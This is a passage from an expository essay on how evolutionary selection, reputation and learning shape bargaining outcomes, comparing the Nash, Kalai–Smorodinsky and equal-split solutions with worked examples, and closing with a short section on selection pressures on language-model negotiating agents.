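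$$0.4\,r=0.2\,\lambda.$$

With a discount rate of 0.1, this gives $\lambda=0.2$, or about an 18 per cent chance of yielding in each unit of time. If both players demand $\alpha$, the general formula is

$$\lambda=\frac{r(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha-1}.$$

Rational players must be indifferent in this way. If an opponent were certain to yield at a particular moment, a player would do better to hold out until just after it, so nobody would yield just before it. And if rational players never yielded, waiting for them would be pointless. Since yielding immediately is as good as anything else a rational player can do, each expects 0.4. Two such players expect 0.8 between them, and the rest of the surplus is lost to delay.

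The stand-off can't go on for ever. If 1 per cent of players are obstinate, the last rational player yields after

$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.01}{0.2}\approx 23$$

units of time, and anyone still holding out must be obstinate. Both sides reach this point together. If player 1 proved its obstinacy earlier, a rational player 2 would give in at that moment. Player 1 would then have refused to yield shortly beforehand, in anticipation of the windfall, and this contradicts the constant rate of yielding.

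Abreu and Gul show that offering a compromise doesn't help a rational player when both sides can make offers frequently. A player who departs from the obstinate demand reveals that it was only pretending to be obstinate. Its opponent may still be obstinate, and so gets its original demand almost at once.

Greed is less rewarding here than it was against adaptive players who recognised it. Suppose one player demands 0.6 and the other 0.7, and each is obstinate with a probability of 1 per cent. The first player offers its opponent more, so the opponent loses more by waiting and will wait only if the first player yields faster. A player who keeps demanding 0.6 therefore convinces its opponent sooner that it is obstinate. To be as convincing as quickly, the player who demands 0.7 has to yield at the start with a probability of 68 per cent. The more moderate player expects about 0.51 and the greedier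 one 0.4. The advantage of moderation grows as obstinate players become rarer, and in some versions of the model it leads to the Nash bargaining solution.

### Why obstinate players survive

Abreu and Gul take the presence of obstinate players as given. These players never yield, even when yielding is plainly better, but they lose very little by this mistake, so selection would not necessarily remove them.

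An obstinate player who demands 0.6 does the same as a rational player who waits until the end of the stand-off. The difference is that the rational player then accepts 0.4 from an opponent it knows to be obstinate. This matters only if the opponent really is obstinate, which has a probability of $z$, and by then the discounted value of the 0.4 has shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt z$. Never yielding therefore loses

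$$0.4\times z\times\sqrt z.$$

When 1 per cent of players are obstinate, the loss from never yielding is 0.0004. If being rational costs more than that, obstinate players do better and become more common. As their share grows, they meet each other more often, and the loss from never yielding rises until it equals the cost of being rational. The obstinate share settles at about 1.8 per cent when that cost is 0.001, and at about 8.5 per cent when it is 0.01.

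Abreu and Sethi (2003) proved in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* that if rationality has any positive cost, an evolutionarily stable population must contain some obstinate players. When obstinate players are rare enough, a player loses less by never yielding than by bearing the cost of rationality, however small that cost is.

Abreu and Sethi's notion of stability has to cover both how rational players bargain and how many players there are of each type. Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, independently developed essentially the same concept and called it an evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the short run, the mix of types is fixed, and rational players choose as well as they can given what they can infer from the evidence about their opponents. In the long run, the mix adjusts until all surviving types earn the same and no other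 type could earn more. Abreu and Sethi also require the incumbents to earn more than the population average after a small group of newcomers arrives.

This requirement restricts which obstinate types can coexist. If some players always demand $\alpha$, others must always demand $1-\alpha$. In *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain that the modest players keep out newcomers who demand more than $\alpha$, because the two can't reach a deal.

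Suppose a population has greedy obstinate players who demand 0.6, modest obstinate players who demand 0.4, and rational players who all imitate the greedy ones. Suppose also that being rational lowers a player's payoff by 0.001, and that two modest players who meet get 0.4 each and waste the rest. A modest player then gets 0.4 from everyone. A rational player gets 0.6 from modest opponents and expects 0.4 from the others, so the extra 0.2 offsets the 0.001 if modest players make up 0.5 per cent of the population. About 1.8 per cent of players are greedy and obstinate, as before, and every type has a net payoff of 0.4.

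Suppose a newcomer always demands 0.65. A rational player could make the same demand but lower it to 0.6 when it meets a modest opponent, from whom the newcomer would get nothing. Demanding 0.65 can't make the newcomer much better off against the other opponents, because rational players would copy the demand if it did. So the newcomer earns at least 0.003 less than a rational player before counting the effort of thinking, and not having to think adds only 0.001 to its payoff.

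A fair newcomer fails for a different reason. When one player demands 0.5 and the other 0.6, the stand-off lasts only about half as long as when both demand 0.6. This makes the 0.4 that a fair player forgoes by never yielding to an obstinate opponent worth more. The loss is about 0.0027, which again exceeds the cost of being rational, so a population that wastes a fifth of its surplus can keep out players who would split equally.

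The same calculation works for other pairs of demands, again with a cost of 0.001:

| Greedy and modest demands | Modest obstinate share | Greedy obstinate share | Rational share | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 and 0.499 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.499 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 5% | 0.3% | 95% | 0.49 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2% | 27% | 73% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1% | 60% | 40% | 0.1 |
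| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 0.01 |

The outcome ranges from an almost perfect equal split to the loss of nearly everything. Abreu and Sethi found the same in their more general model. In the 2001 version of their paper, they add that obstinate players are most common when either hardly any of the surplus or almost all of it is wasted. The table suggests why. Near the equal split, a rational player gains only 0.002 from each modest opponent, so there must be many modest opponents before thinking is worth the effort. At the other extreme, yielding gains a player only 0.01, so one who never yields loses little.

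A cost of being adaptive therefore has different effects in the two models. When players can recognise commitment and the surplus is known, the cost secures the equal split. When players can't recognise commitment, it explains why some of them are obstinate but not what they demand. In Friedman and Singh's model, which concerns revenge after a breach of trust, the long-run requirement reduces seven families of equilibria to two points. They note that Abreu and Sethi's bargaining model still has a continuum of equilibria.

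Some other work on the complexity of bargaining strategies also leaves the division open. *Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining with an Asymmetric Breakdown Point* (Torstensson, 2005) models strategies as automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states. Selection depends on the strategies' complexity as well as their payoffs. Negotiations may break down, in which case one player gets more than the other. In this model, stable strategies reach agreement immediately. But when the better-placed player's breakdown payoff exceeds half the surplus, any division that gives this player at least that payoff can be stable.

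### One rule for many games

All these costs arise when players face the same game repeatedly. If they face many different games, a fixed response to each could be harder to manage than a general method for working out what to do. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, examines this trade-off.

In its game, which is not a demand game, each player chooses a number, such as a level of effort, that raises or lowers the other's payoff. Some players always choose the same number. Others, the optimisers, maximise their own payoff plus some multiple of their opponent's. They are altruistic if the multiple is positive and spiteful if it is negative. Because players know each other's preferences, an optimiser's preferences also act as a commitment, and its opponents adjust to them.

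The paper's first proposition is that no strategy is evolutionarily stable without complexity costs. Always playing the game's ordinary equilibrium action is neutrally stable, but selfish optimisers can enter such a population because they choose the same action among themselves. Similarly, if altruistic or spiteful optimisers are stable against other optimisers, a player with a fixed action can enter by always playing the action they choose.

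The second proposition adds a cost for optimising in a single game. With any positive cost, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play the ordinary equilibrium action without optimising, and this is evolutionarily stable. This resembles the result for fair players at the start of this section. But the proposition assumes that the game has one equilibrium and that every action has a single best reply. The demand game meets neither condition. For example, any demand is a best reply to an opponent who claims everything. So we can't use the proposition to work out which fixed demand would win.

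When players face several games, the paper's model also includes a cost for each separate number that a strategy uses. A player with a different fixed action for every game incurs this cost once per game. An optimiser can use one preference throughout and incur it only once, in addition to the cost of optimising.

For example, suppose a trader sells ten kinds of goods, and remembering a fixed price for each kind costs 0.005, or 0.05 in total. Suppose adapting costs 0.035 however many kinds there are, with 0.03 for working out the best reply and 0.005 for remembering the one number it needs. Adapting then costs less than fixed prices, but with only five kinds of goods, fixed prices would cost less, at 0.025.

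The paper explores the trade-off by simulation. Players divide their time between two games, which differ in how each player's choice affects the other player. In each round, a few players switch to a random strategy, and everyone else switches to the strategy that does best, after complexity costs, against a randomly chosen member of the population. In most experiments, the charge per number was close to the smallest value that made the population almost always settle on optimising.

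Even then, players sometimes used the same fixed action in both games, either because the games were too similar or because one was very rare. Otherwise, altruistic or spiteful optimisers took over. When players affected each other weakly in one game and strongly in the other, the second game largely determined which preferences evolved, even if they played it less than half the time.

Another experiment varied the charge. Without it, most populations played the ordinary equilibrium of each game and earned close to the lowest total payoff observed. With a large enough charge, all of them switched to optimising. Total payoffs were then highest for some mixtures of games and nearly lowest for others, as one would expect if some populations become altruistic and others spiteful. At intermediate charges, some populations alternated between optimising and using a separate fixed action for each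 game.

These results show that a penalty for each special rule can favour optimisers, but not that such penalties are common. The paper acknowledges that the penalties needed may look unrealistically large. It defends them on the grounds that a player has to learn to optimise only once, whereas a player with many special rules has to keep learning new ones and recognising when each applies. The paper suggests something similar could happen when AI systems learn by trial and error, since developers often penalise complex strategies in training, but it does not test this.

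The argument is also weaker for bargaining than for games in general, because a single fixed rule can cover many bargaining problems. The trader with ten kinds of goods could insist on half the gains from every sale, if those gains can be measured, and would need to remember only one number. Being adaptive is simpler only if no such rule works across the situations a player faces.

Complexity costs may also protect wasteful populations. In the two-stage game described earlier, where 98 per cent of players committed to 0.99, the only newcomer who could spread was one who treated everyone else like a greedy player but split equally with its own kind. The paper points out that such a player has to distinguish between opponents and should therefore bear a complexity cost. If that cost is 0.001, newcomers need to make up about 0.2 per cent of the population before their deals with each other offset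 it, so a single newcomer in a large population would die out.

### Imitation in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model with human participants. As Fanning and Wolitzky describe the experiment, two players first made demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, either player could yield at any moment, but neither could change their own demand. In the main treatment, participants didn't know whether their opponent was another participant or a computer that never gave up a fixed demand. In a control treatment, the opponent was always another participant.

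Participants made the computer's demands more often when they might be facing a computer, so they seem to have understood the benefit of being mistaken for one. Embrey and colleagues also found players whose opening demands accommodated the computer's. These look like the modest players that Abreu and Sethi's theory requires alongside greedy ones. But the experiment did not let successful types multiply, so it can't show that selection would preserve them.

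The numerical predictions were less accurate. Participants made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than the model predicts. Many demanded an equal split instead of imitating the computer. Abreu and Gul's claim that any departure from an obstinate demand leads to immediate surrender also fits poorly with what people do. Fanning and Wolitzky report that in earlier experiments with free-form bargaining, players often changed their demands slightly without quickly reaching agreement.

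Those earlier experiments suggest where obstinate demands come from. In one by Roth and Malouf, pairs divided the chances of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Agreements clustered around two divisions, one giving both players the same chance and the other giving the player with the smaller prize a 75 per cent chance, which made their expected winnings equal. When the prizes were the same, everyone split the chances equally. People may hold out for a demand because they think it is fair. If so, the available ideas of fairness limit which obstinate types a population contains.

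Whether it pays to pretend to be obstinate also depends on what players can get without a deal. Suppose both players in the earlier example could walk away with 0.45. Neither would accept 0.4 from an opponent who seemed truly obstinate, so pretending would only drive the other side away. Compte and Jehiel showed that rational players in this position agree at once, on the same terms as if obstinate players didn't exist. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, a later experiment found that outside options reduced imitation of the computer but didn't make bargaining more efficient, because participants walked away too often.

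### When the committed player pays

In all these models, the adaptive or rational player is at a disadvantage. But commitment can also hurt the player who makes it. A union leader who promises to resign unless wages rise, for example, risks their career. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* deducts a small amount from players' payoffs whenever they commit and nothing when they stay flexible.

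Players in this model decide in every period whether to commit, rather than being obstinate by nature. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they agreed on. A concession therefore sets a precedent, which gives players a reason to pay for a commitment to half.

The players can't both commit to half every time, because a player who was sure the opponent would ask for only half could save the cost of commitment by staying flexible. The opponent could then take everything. In equilibrium, committing to half, staying flexible and demanding everything are equally attractive. Suppose that players value money in proportion to its amount, that commitment costs 0.01, and that a payoff in the next period is worth 99 per cent of one today. When the last division was equal, each player commits to half about 99 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 1 per cent of the time, and demands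 everything in about 1 period out of 5,000.

Demands for everything are rare, but they are enough to keep players committed to half. A flexible player who meets one gets nothing in that period and, because of the precedent, can expect nothing afterwards. The small chance of this loss exactly offsets what the player saves by not committing.

The result of selection would be different if types spread according to what they earn in each meeting. If fair players and greedy players, who demand everything, pay 0.01 per meeting in the game with a known surplus while adaptive players pay nothing, adaptive players always earn more than fair ones and replace them. Demanding everything becomes profitable once the fair players are gone, and the population settles at 98 per cent greedy and 2 per cent adaptive, with everyone earning 0.01. A few fair newcomers can't reverse this, because the half share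 they get from the occasional adaptive opponent only just covers the cost of their commitment.

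## When commitment leads to the Nash bargaining solution

When the surplus is known, Ellingsen's populations settle on an equal split. The Nash bargaining solution also gives an equal split when the two players are in the same position, but so do other bargaining solutions. Ellingsen's result therefore doesn't show that selection for commitment leads to the Nash solution in particular.

The egalitarian solution gives both players the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. If the players are interchangeable, both solutions give each player half.

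The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions can differ from one another, and from an equal split of the money, when the players' positions differ. In the earlier example, where player 1's utility was the share $x$ and player 2's was $\sqrt{1-x}$, the Nash solution gave player 1 two thirds. The whole surplus is worth 1 to either player, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires $x=\sqrt{1-x}$, which gives player 1 about 0.618. The egalitarian solution gives the same share, but only because both utility scales run from 0 to 1. Doubling player 2's utility numbers would not change player 2's preferences, but it would raise player 1's egalitarian share to 0.828 and leave the shares under the other two solutions unchanged.

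We therefore need two groups in different positions to find out which solution a population reaches. We give sellers player 1's utility and buyers player 2's.

### Why small mistakes favour the Nash division

H. Peyton Young built a model of this kind in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) restates and extends it. In each round, one seller and one buyer meet and simultaneously commit to demands. Neither knows anything about the other as an individual. Each sees a random sample of the other side's demands from recent rounds and makes the demand that would do best on average against that sample.

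If sellers have recently always asked for $x$ and buyers for $1-x$, every sample leads them to make the same demands again, so the convention sustains itself. If nobody makes mistakes and each sample covers less than half of the rounds that people remember, the populations settle on some convention, which can be any division.

Now suppose that players occasionally make mistakes. A seller who is used to getting $x$ finds that a fraction $p$ of the buyers in the sample asked for slightly more, by a step $\delta$. If the seller sticks to $x$, the expected payoff is $(1-p)\,u(x)$, where $u$ is the seller's utility. Giving way by $\delta$ secures $u(x-\delta)$. The seller gives way when

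$$p\ge\frac{u(x)-u(x-\delta)}{u(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of the seller's utility that the concession would cost. The same goes for buyers, so the side that loses proportionally less from a small concession is easier to move. With steps of 0.01, these are the mistakes it takes, as a percentage of a sample:

| Sellers' share | Buyers' mistakes that move sellers | Sellers' mistakes that move buyers |
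|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00% | 1.01% |
| 0.618 | 1.62% | 1.32% |
| 0.667 | 1.50% | 1.51% |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 2.53% |

At an equal split, buyers give way after about half as many mistakes as sellers would, so the convention tends to shift in the sellers' favour. At 0.8 it tends to shift back. The convention that takes the most mistakes to upset is the one where the two sides are equally hard to move. For very small steps, this means

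$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)}=\frac{v'(1-x)}{v(1-x)},$$

where $v$ is the buyers' utility. This is also the condition for the product $u(x)\,v(1-x)$ to be at its largest, so the most durable convention is the Nash solution.

As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend almost all their time at the convention that is hardest to upset, which theorists call stochastically stable. The small differences in the table are enough to have this effect because they are differences in how many mistakes must occur together. Suppose that players sample 1,000 demands and that one demand in 10,000 is a mistake in the relevant direction. Upsetting the equal split takes about 10 mistakes in one sample, while upsetting the Nash division takes about 15, which is more than ten billion times less likely.

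The weakness of the result is that populations this careful would stay at their first convention for longer than any society lasts, because even 10 mistakes occur in only about one sample in 40 quadrillion. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, note that the waiting times get longer as populations grow. The prediction is more useful for small groups, or for people who consult only a few past cases and often experiment.

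### Information, leftovers and anticipation

The number of mistakes needed is the percentage in the table multiplied by the sample size, so it takes more mistakes to move the side that consults more past cases, and that side gets a larger share. If buyers in the example sampled twice as many demands as sellers, the most durable convention would be an even split. This would happen because the buyers' better information made up for their weaker position, though an observer might take it for a norm of fairness.

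Agastya changed what happens when the two demands leave something over. Each side's demand becomes a minimum, and each side also collects a fixed fraction of the leftovers. One would expect the side that collects more to do better. In the long run it does worse. Lowering its minimum costs it little, because it recovers most of the difference whenever the other side asks for the usual amount, so a few high demands are enough to make it give way. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, and sellers collect 80 per cent of any leftovers while buyers collect 20, the sellers' long-run share is about 20 per cent. (Agastya assumes that mistakes are never more than one step away from a best reply.)

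*Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) includes some players who work out the other side's best reply to recent play and then make the best reply to that. This is sometimes an advantage, but if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome.

The example of a clever seller at the equal split explains the condition about information. The seller looks at a sample of past demands by other sellers, and if about 1 per cent were too high, expects buyers to give way and asks for more. When both sides sample 1,000 demands, this takes 10 mistaken demands, the same number needed to move the buyers directly. If sellers sample only 500, 5 are enough. On this reasoning, cleverness would cancel the buyers' advantage from larger samples, and the convention would move back from half towards two thirds.

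### Equal division under many learning rules

Everyone in these models makes some kind of best reply. Khan's finding that only an equal split is neutrally stable applies to a much wider class of rules. The only requirement is that a player responds with $x$ or $1-x$ if every demand in their sample is $x$. Players can therefore imitate, make best replies or try to outguess each other, and they can respond in any way to a mixed sample.

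No population of such players is strictly stable, and only an equal split is neutrally stable. The reason is easiest to see when everyone makes the same demand. If they all ask for 0.4, a newcomer whose rule is to respond with 0.6 gets 0.6. If they all ask for 0.6, they get nothing, while a newcomer who responds with 0.4 gets 0.4. If they all ask for half, both permitted responses are half, so newcomers act like everyone else and earn the same.

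Khan's theorem also rules out the mixture of two thirds modest and one third greedy players, which is stable under the replicator dynamics. Khan's test is stricter: when a newcomer ties with some incumbents, all incumbents must still earn the same. If one greedy player becomes modest, this newcomer ties with the other modest players, but the remaining greedy players now earn slightly more, so the mixture fails the test.

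The theorem covers many ways of learning, but it assumes a single population whose members all bargain with each other from the same position. Like Ellingsen's result, it therefore can't distinguish the Nash solution from rival bargaining solutions.

### Reputation and the larger product

Rational players can also reach the Nash solution without a long history of mistakes, if a few of their possible opponents are obstinate. In the stand-off that Abreu and Gul analysed, rational players imitate obstinate ones and hold out until one side yields. The earlier examples assumed that players value money in proportion to its amount. With other utilities, the outcome depends on the Nash product.

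Suppose player 1 demands $x_1$, while player 2's demand would leave player 1 with only $x_2$. Both discount the future at a rate $r$. By the same indifference condition as before, player 1's rate of yielding is

$$\lambda_1=\frac{r\,v(1-x_1)}{v(1-x_2)-v(1-x_1)},$$

and player 2's is

$$\lambda_2=\frac{r\,u(x_2)}{u(x_1)-u(x_2)}.$$

The player who yields at the higher rate has the advantage, and the other gives in at the very start with a probability that approaches 1 as obstinate players become rare. Rearranging the two expressions shows that $\lambda_1$ is larger exactly when

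$$u(x_1)\,v(1-x_1)>u(x_2)\,v(1-x_2).$$

Each demand implies a division, and the player whose division has the larger product wins. No demand can beat the Nash demand.

In the square-root example, let player 1 demand two thirds and player 2 demand half. Player 1 then yields at a rate of $4.45r$ and player 2 at $3r$. Player 2 gives in immediately 78 per cent of the time if each player is obstinate with a probability of 1 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time if that probability is one in a million. Demanding more doesn't help player 1 either. A demand of 0.75 loses to a player 2 who asks for one third, because it gives a product of utilities of 0.375, below the 0.385 at the Nash solution.

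Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, proved a much more general version, in which the parties also affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate. Nash had proposed in 1953 that such players first choose what to do if there is no deal, knowing that they will then bargain from there. A threat helps the side that makes it if it hurts the other side more. Suppose a union and an employer are sharing a surplus of 1. If each would get 0.2 while the dispute lasts, they split the surplus equally. If a strike lowers the union's payoff to 0.1 and the employer's to 0, the Nash solution gives the union 0.55.

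Abreu and Pearce found that a rational player can get almost all of this Nash payoff by imitating one simple type, which always asks for the Nash share and carries out the Nash threat. The result holds even if other obstinate types follow complicated plans, such as hardening their demands over time or rewarding concessions. A complicated opponent may do better for a while, but the player who imitates the simple type still does better over the whole stand-off.

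The proof requires that the simple type exist on both sides, that obstinate players be rare but not vastly rarer on one side than the other, that the parties be able to sign binding contracts, and that they be equally patient. In Abreu and Gul's model, when utility is linear in money and obstinate types are varied but very rare, player 1's share is $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the players' discount rates. A player who discounts the future twice as fast as the opponent therefore gets half as much.

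Obstinate players must also announce their plans truthfully at the start. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, examined what happens if some don't. Suppose some players claim to be the Nash type and act like it for a long time, but eventually accept anything. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that if these players outnumber the real Nash type, an opponent has reason to wait. The outcome then depends on how common the various types are.

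### What a deadline changes

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) studies negotiations that end at a random moment before some final date. If the obstinate types make fixed demands, the division approaches the Nash solution regardless of how impatient each party is.

If obstinate players are very rare, a player needs a long time to convince the other that they are obstinate, so the stand-off lasts until close to the final date. By then the risk of losing the deal is far greater than the interest lost by waiting. This risk is the same for both parties, so it acts like a shared discount rate. The model also accounts for a familiar pattern in negotiations: many deals come at the start, few in the middle and many just before the deadline, while some talks fail.

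The Nash solution no longer emerges if obstinate players can follow a schedule of changing demands. The division then approaches the one that two rational players would reach by taking turns to make offers. If both value money in proportion, and $h$ is the risk per unit of time that the deadline arrives, player 1's share $\alpha$ in that solution changes over time according to

$$2\,\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=(r_1+h)\,\alpha-(r_2+h)(1-\alpha).$$

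Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment during one year, and the yearly discount rates are 1 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2. With fixed demands, the two split equally. With changing demands, player 1's share is about 0.41 at the start and would rise to half by the end of the year. With no deadline, it would be 0.09. A type that follows this schedule asks for less when its impatience puts it at a disadvantage, so it outlasts an opponent who asks for more than its scheduled share.

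Complicated types therefore undo the Nash result in Fanning's model but not in Abreu and Pearce's, because the environments differ. When parties are equally patient and their situation doesn't change, taking turns making frequent offers also leads to the Nash division, so changing demands over time brings no advantage. In Fanning's model, patience differs and the risk of a breakdown grows over time.

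*Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* extends these results to cases where the deadline is known but agreements take an uncertain time to complete. For example, two sports clubs can agree on a player's transfer before a midnight deadline and still lose the deal because the paperwork arrives late.

Uncertainty about the future can also prevent a compromise. In *No compromise* (Fanning 2018), the parties don't know how much delay will hurt each of them, as when an election will determine which political party suffers more from a deadlock. Rational players may then demand almost everything and wait to find out, even when obstinate players are vanishingly rare.

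### How much flexibility can each side afford?

None of these models includes the recognition that Ellingsen's depends on. To add it, suppose that a convention gives sellers $x$ and buyers $1-x$. Some members of each population insist on their usual share. The rest are adaptive, so they concede to anyone committed to a different share and otherwise follow the convention. How many adaptive members can each population have before the other side can profit by demanding more than its usual share?

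If a seller demands the whole surplus, adaptive buyers concede it and firm ones refuse, so the seller's average payoff is the share of buyers who are adaptive. The seller does better than usual if this share is greater than $x$, the usual payoff. A buyer who demands everything does better than other buyers if the share of sellers who are adaptive is greater than $\sqrt{1-x}$.

If a greedy newcomer can ask for only 0.01 more than usual, the other side can be much more flexible, just as in Ellingsen's model. The table gives the largest adaptive share that keeps greed unprofitable:

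| Sellers' share | Adaptive buyers, if sellers may demand everything | Adaptive sellers, if buyers may demand everything | Adaptive buyers, if sellers may add 0.01 | Adaptive sellers, if buyers may add 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.618 | 62% | 62% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.667 | 67% | 58% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 45% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

How safe a convention is depends on the side with the lower limit on flexibility. When newcomers may demand everything, the convention with the highest lower limit is 0.618, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has the highest lower limit for other utilities, because the limits are $u(x)/u(1)$ and $v(1-x)/v(1)$, each side's payoff as a fraction of its best possible payoff, and the solution makes these fractions equal. When newcomers can ask for only slightly more than usual, the limits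 are equal at the Nash solution, because they depend on how much a small gain is worth compared with what a newcomer already has.

Between these extremes, the best convention doesn't move steadily from one solution to the other. It gives sellers 0.68 if newcomers can add at most 0.1. If newcomers can add at most 0.3, it gives sellers 0.70, which is more than either solution gives them. So a limit on greed doesn't always lead to the Nash solution or something close to it.

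The calculation also doesn't show that a population will move to the safest convention. All four conventions in the table, including the one that gives sellers 80 per cent, last if enough players on both sides are firm. Recognisable commitment mainly protects whatever division already exists.

Safer conventions might still become more common over a long period because they break down less often, but the effect is slight if only chance changes the number of adaptive players. In large enough populations, the probability that a rare adaptive type reaches a given share by chance is inversely proportional to that share. When newcomers may demand everything, the frequency of breakdowns is therefore proportional to $1/x+1/\sqrt{1-x}$, which is 3.24 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 3.23 at the Nash solution and 3.41 at an equal split. The weaker side's limit matters much more if being adaptive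 lowers a player's payoff, because selection then opposes each further rise in the number of adaptive players.

### Mistakes and deliberate experiments

Whether change comes in leaps or small steps also explains a result about contract games. In these games, a member of each population names a contract, and both get nothing unless they name the same one, whereas in the demand game the two demands only need to be compatible.

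Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, applies the contract game to property in marriage. Spouses can own their property jointly, which is worth 3 to each, or one can own everything, which is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other. If only one sex owns property, the other will try the opposite arrangement once a sixth of potential partners propose it. Neither sex abandons joint ownership until at least three eighths of potential partners propose another arrangement. Extreme customs are easy to dislodge because the group that does badly under them will switch when a small share of partners propose something else.

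Young proved that the long-run outcome in contract games approximately maximises the worse-off group's payoff, where each group's payoff is measured as a fraction of the most it could get. This outcome is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003) found that random mistakes select the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the contract game and the Nash solution in the demand game.

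Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, doubt that people depart from custom at random. Employers who lock out their workers, for example, do so because they want better terms. So Naidu and colleagues let players experiment only with contracts that they would prefer to the current one. Their example has three contracts:

| Payoffs to the two groups | Product | Fractions of best payoff | Total with random mistakes | Total with deliberate experiments |
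|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 60 | 300 | 14% and 100% | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| 12 and 20 | 240 | 33% and 33% | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 36 and 1 | 36 | 100% and 2% | 0.37 | 1.69 |

Each total in the last two columns is the sum of the smallest fractions of a group that must depart from custom to shift it from each of the other two contracts to the one in that row. The contract with the lowest total is the long-run outcome. Random mistakes select the second contract, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and deliberate experiments select the first, the Nash solution.

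Moving from the first contract to the second benefits the first group. The first group follows once 29 per cent of the second group name the new contract by mistake, against their own interest. If experiments are deliberate, the first group has to push for the change itself, and the second group follows only when 75 per cent of the first group insist.

Random mistakes make large changes in the contract easy, because a group readily switches to a contract that is far better for it. Each group therefore compares its current payoff with its best one, as it did when newcomers could demand everything. Deliberate experiments make small changes easier, because the other group concedes more readily when it loses little, and these small changes lead to the Nash solution.

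In the demand game, both kinds of departure select the Nash solution if the two groups are the same size. If the groups differ in size, deliberate experiments favour the smaller one. A few people experimenting make up a larger fraction of a small group, so a small group is more likely to reach, by chance, the fraction at which the other side gives way. If 100 sellers bargain with 200 buyers and both value money in proportion to its amount, the sellers end up with about two thirds.

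Hwang and Rey-Bellet found that the kind of departure matters even in the demand game if people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. They made the probability of each choice proportional to $e^{\beta\pi}$, where $\pi$ is its expected payoff and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The Nash solution still emerges if players can err in any direction, but the long-run division is more equal than the Nash solution if they experiment only in their own favour.

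### When the claim is true

Commitment can drive two populations in unequal positions to the Nash solution through learning if customs change by small steps, both sides are equally well informed and equally numerous, and there is enough time for rare departures from custom to accumulate. Random mistakes are enough in the demand game, whether or not players avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot, but in a contract game where all departures are equally likely, people must experiment in their own favour.

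Reputation can produce the Nash solution much faster, within a single negotiation, but only if the players are rational, understand the stand-off, and each have a small chance of meeting someone who really would insist on the Nash share. They must also be equally patient, or else face a common deadline and opponents whose demands never change.

When commitments are recognisable, as in Ellingsen's model, the Nash solution is the safest convention only if newcomers ask for slightly more than usual. But his model allows any demand up to the whole surplus, which makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution the safest division between unequal sides.

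## Selection for commitment among AI agents

Some people and companies now let AI agents shop, negotiate contracts and settle disputes for them. Most of these agents run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can hold a conversation and take actions. Ellingsen's model applies to these agents only if bargaining policies that earn more become more common and agents can recognise what an opponent is committed to before they make their own demands.

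### Do better bargainers spread?

Payoffs could affect which policies survive. Training can reward an agent for winning better terms, developers can keep whichever version bargains best, and users can switch to agents that get them better deals.

The clearest case of selection through training is *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which evolved policies for buyers in price bargaining. At each turn a policy picks one of seven emotions, and the language model writes the buyer's next message as if it felt that emotion. A policy scores nothing if the talks fail; otherwise its score rises with the buyer's savings and falls slightly with the number of rounds. The program copies high-scoring policies more often, combines them and alters them at random. In 20 scenarios, with three language models as buyers and sellers, the evolved buyers saved more and reached more deals than buyers with one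 fixed emotion or none.

The sellers, however, never changed. If they had also been under selection, tougher sellers might have spread in response. The experiment therefore shows that selection can improve a bargaining policy, but not where selection on both sides would lead.

Developers' choices may depend little on what agents earn in use. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) describes five agents whose developers revised their policies over several rounds and then froze them before an evaluation. The agents' earnings in that evaluation did not change their rules or underlying models.

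Trends in cooperation differ between developers, which doesn't suggest a single selection pressure across the industry. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across successive Google models. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how each company trains its models.

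*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that language models cooperated more as the stakes rose, whereas higher stakes make defection more dominant in a model of selection where players imitate whoever earns more.

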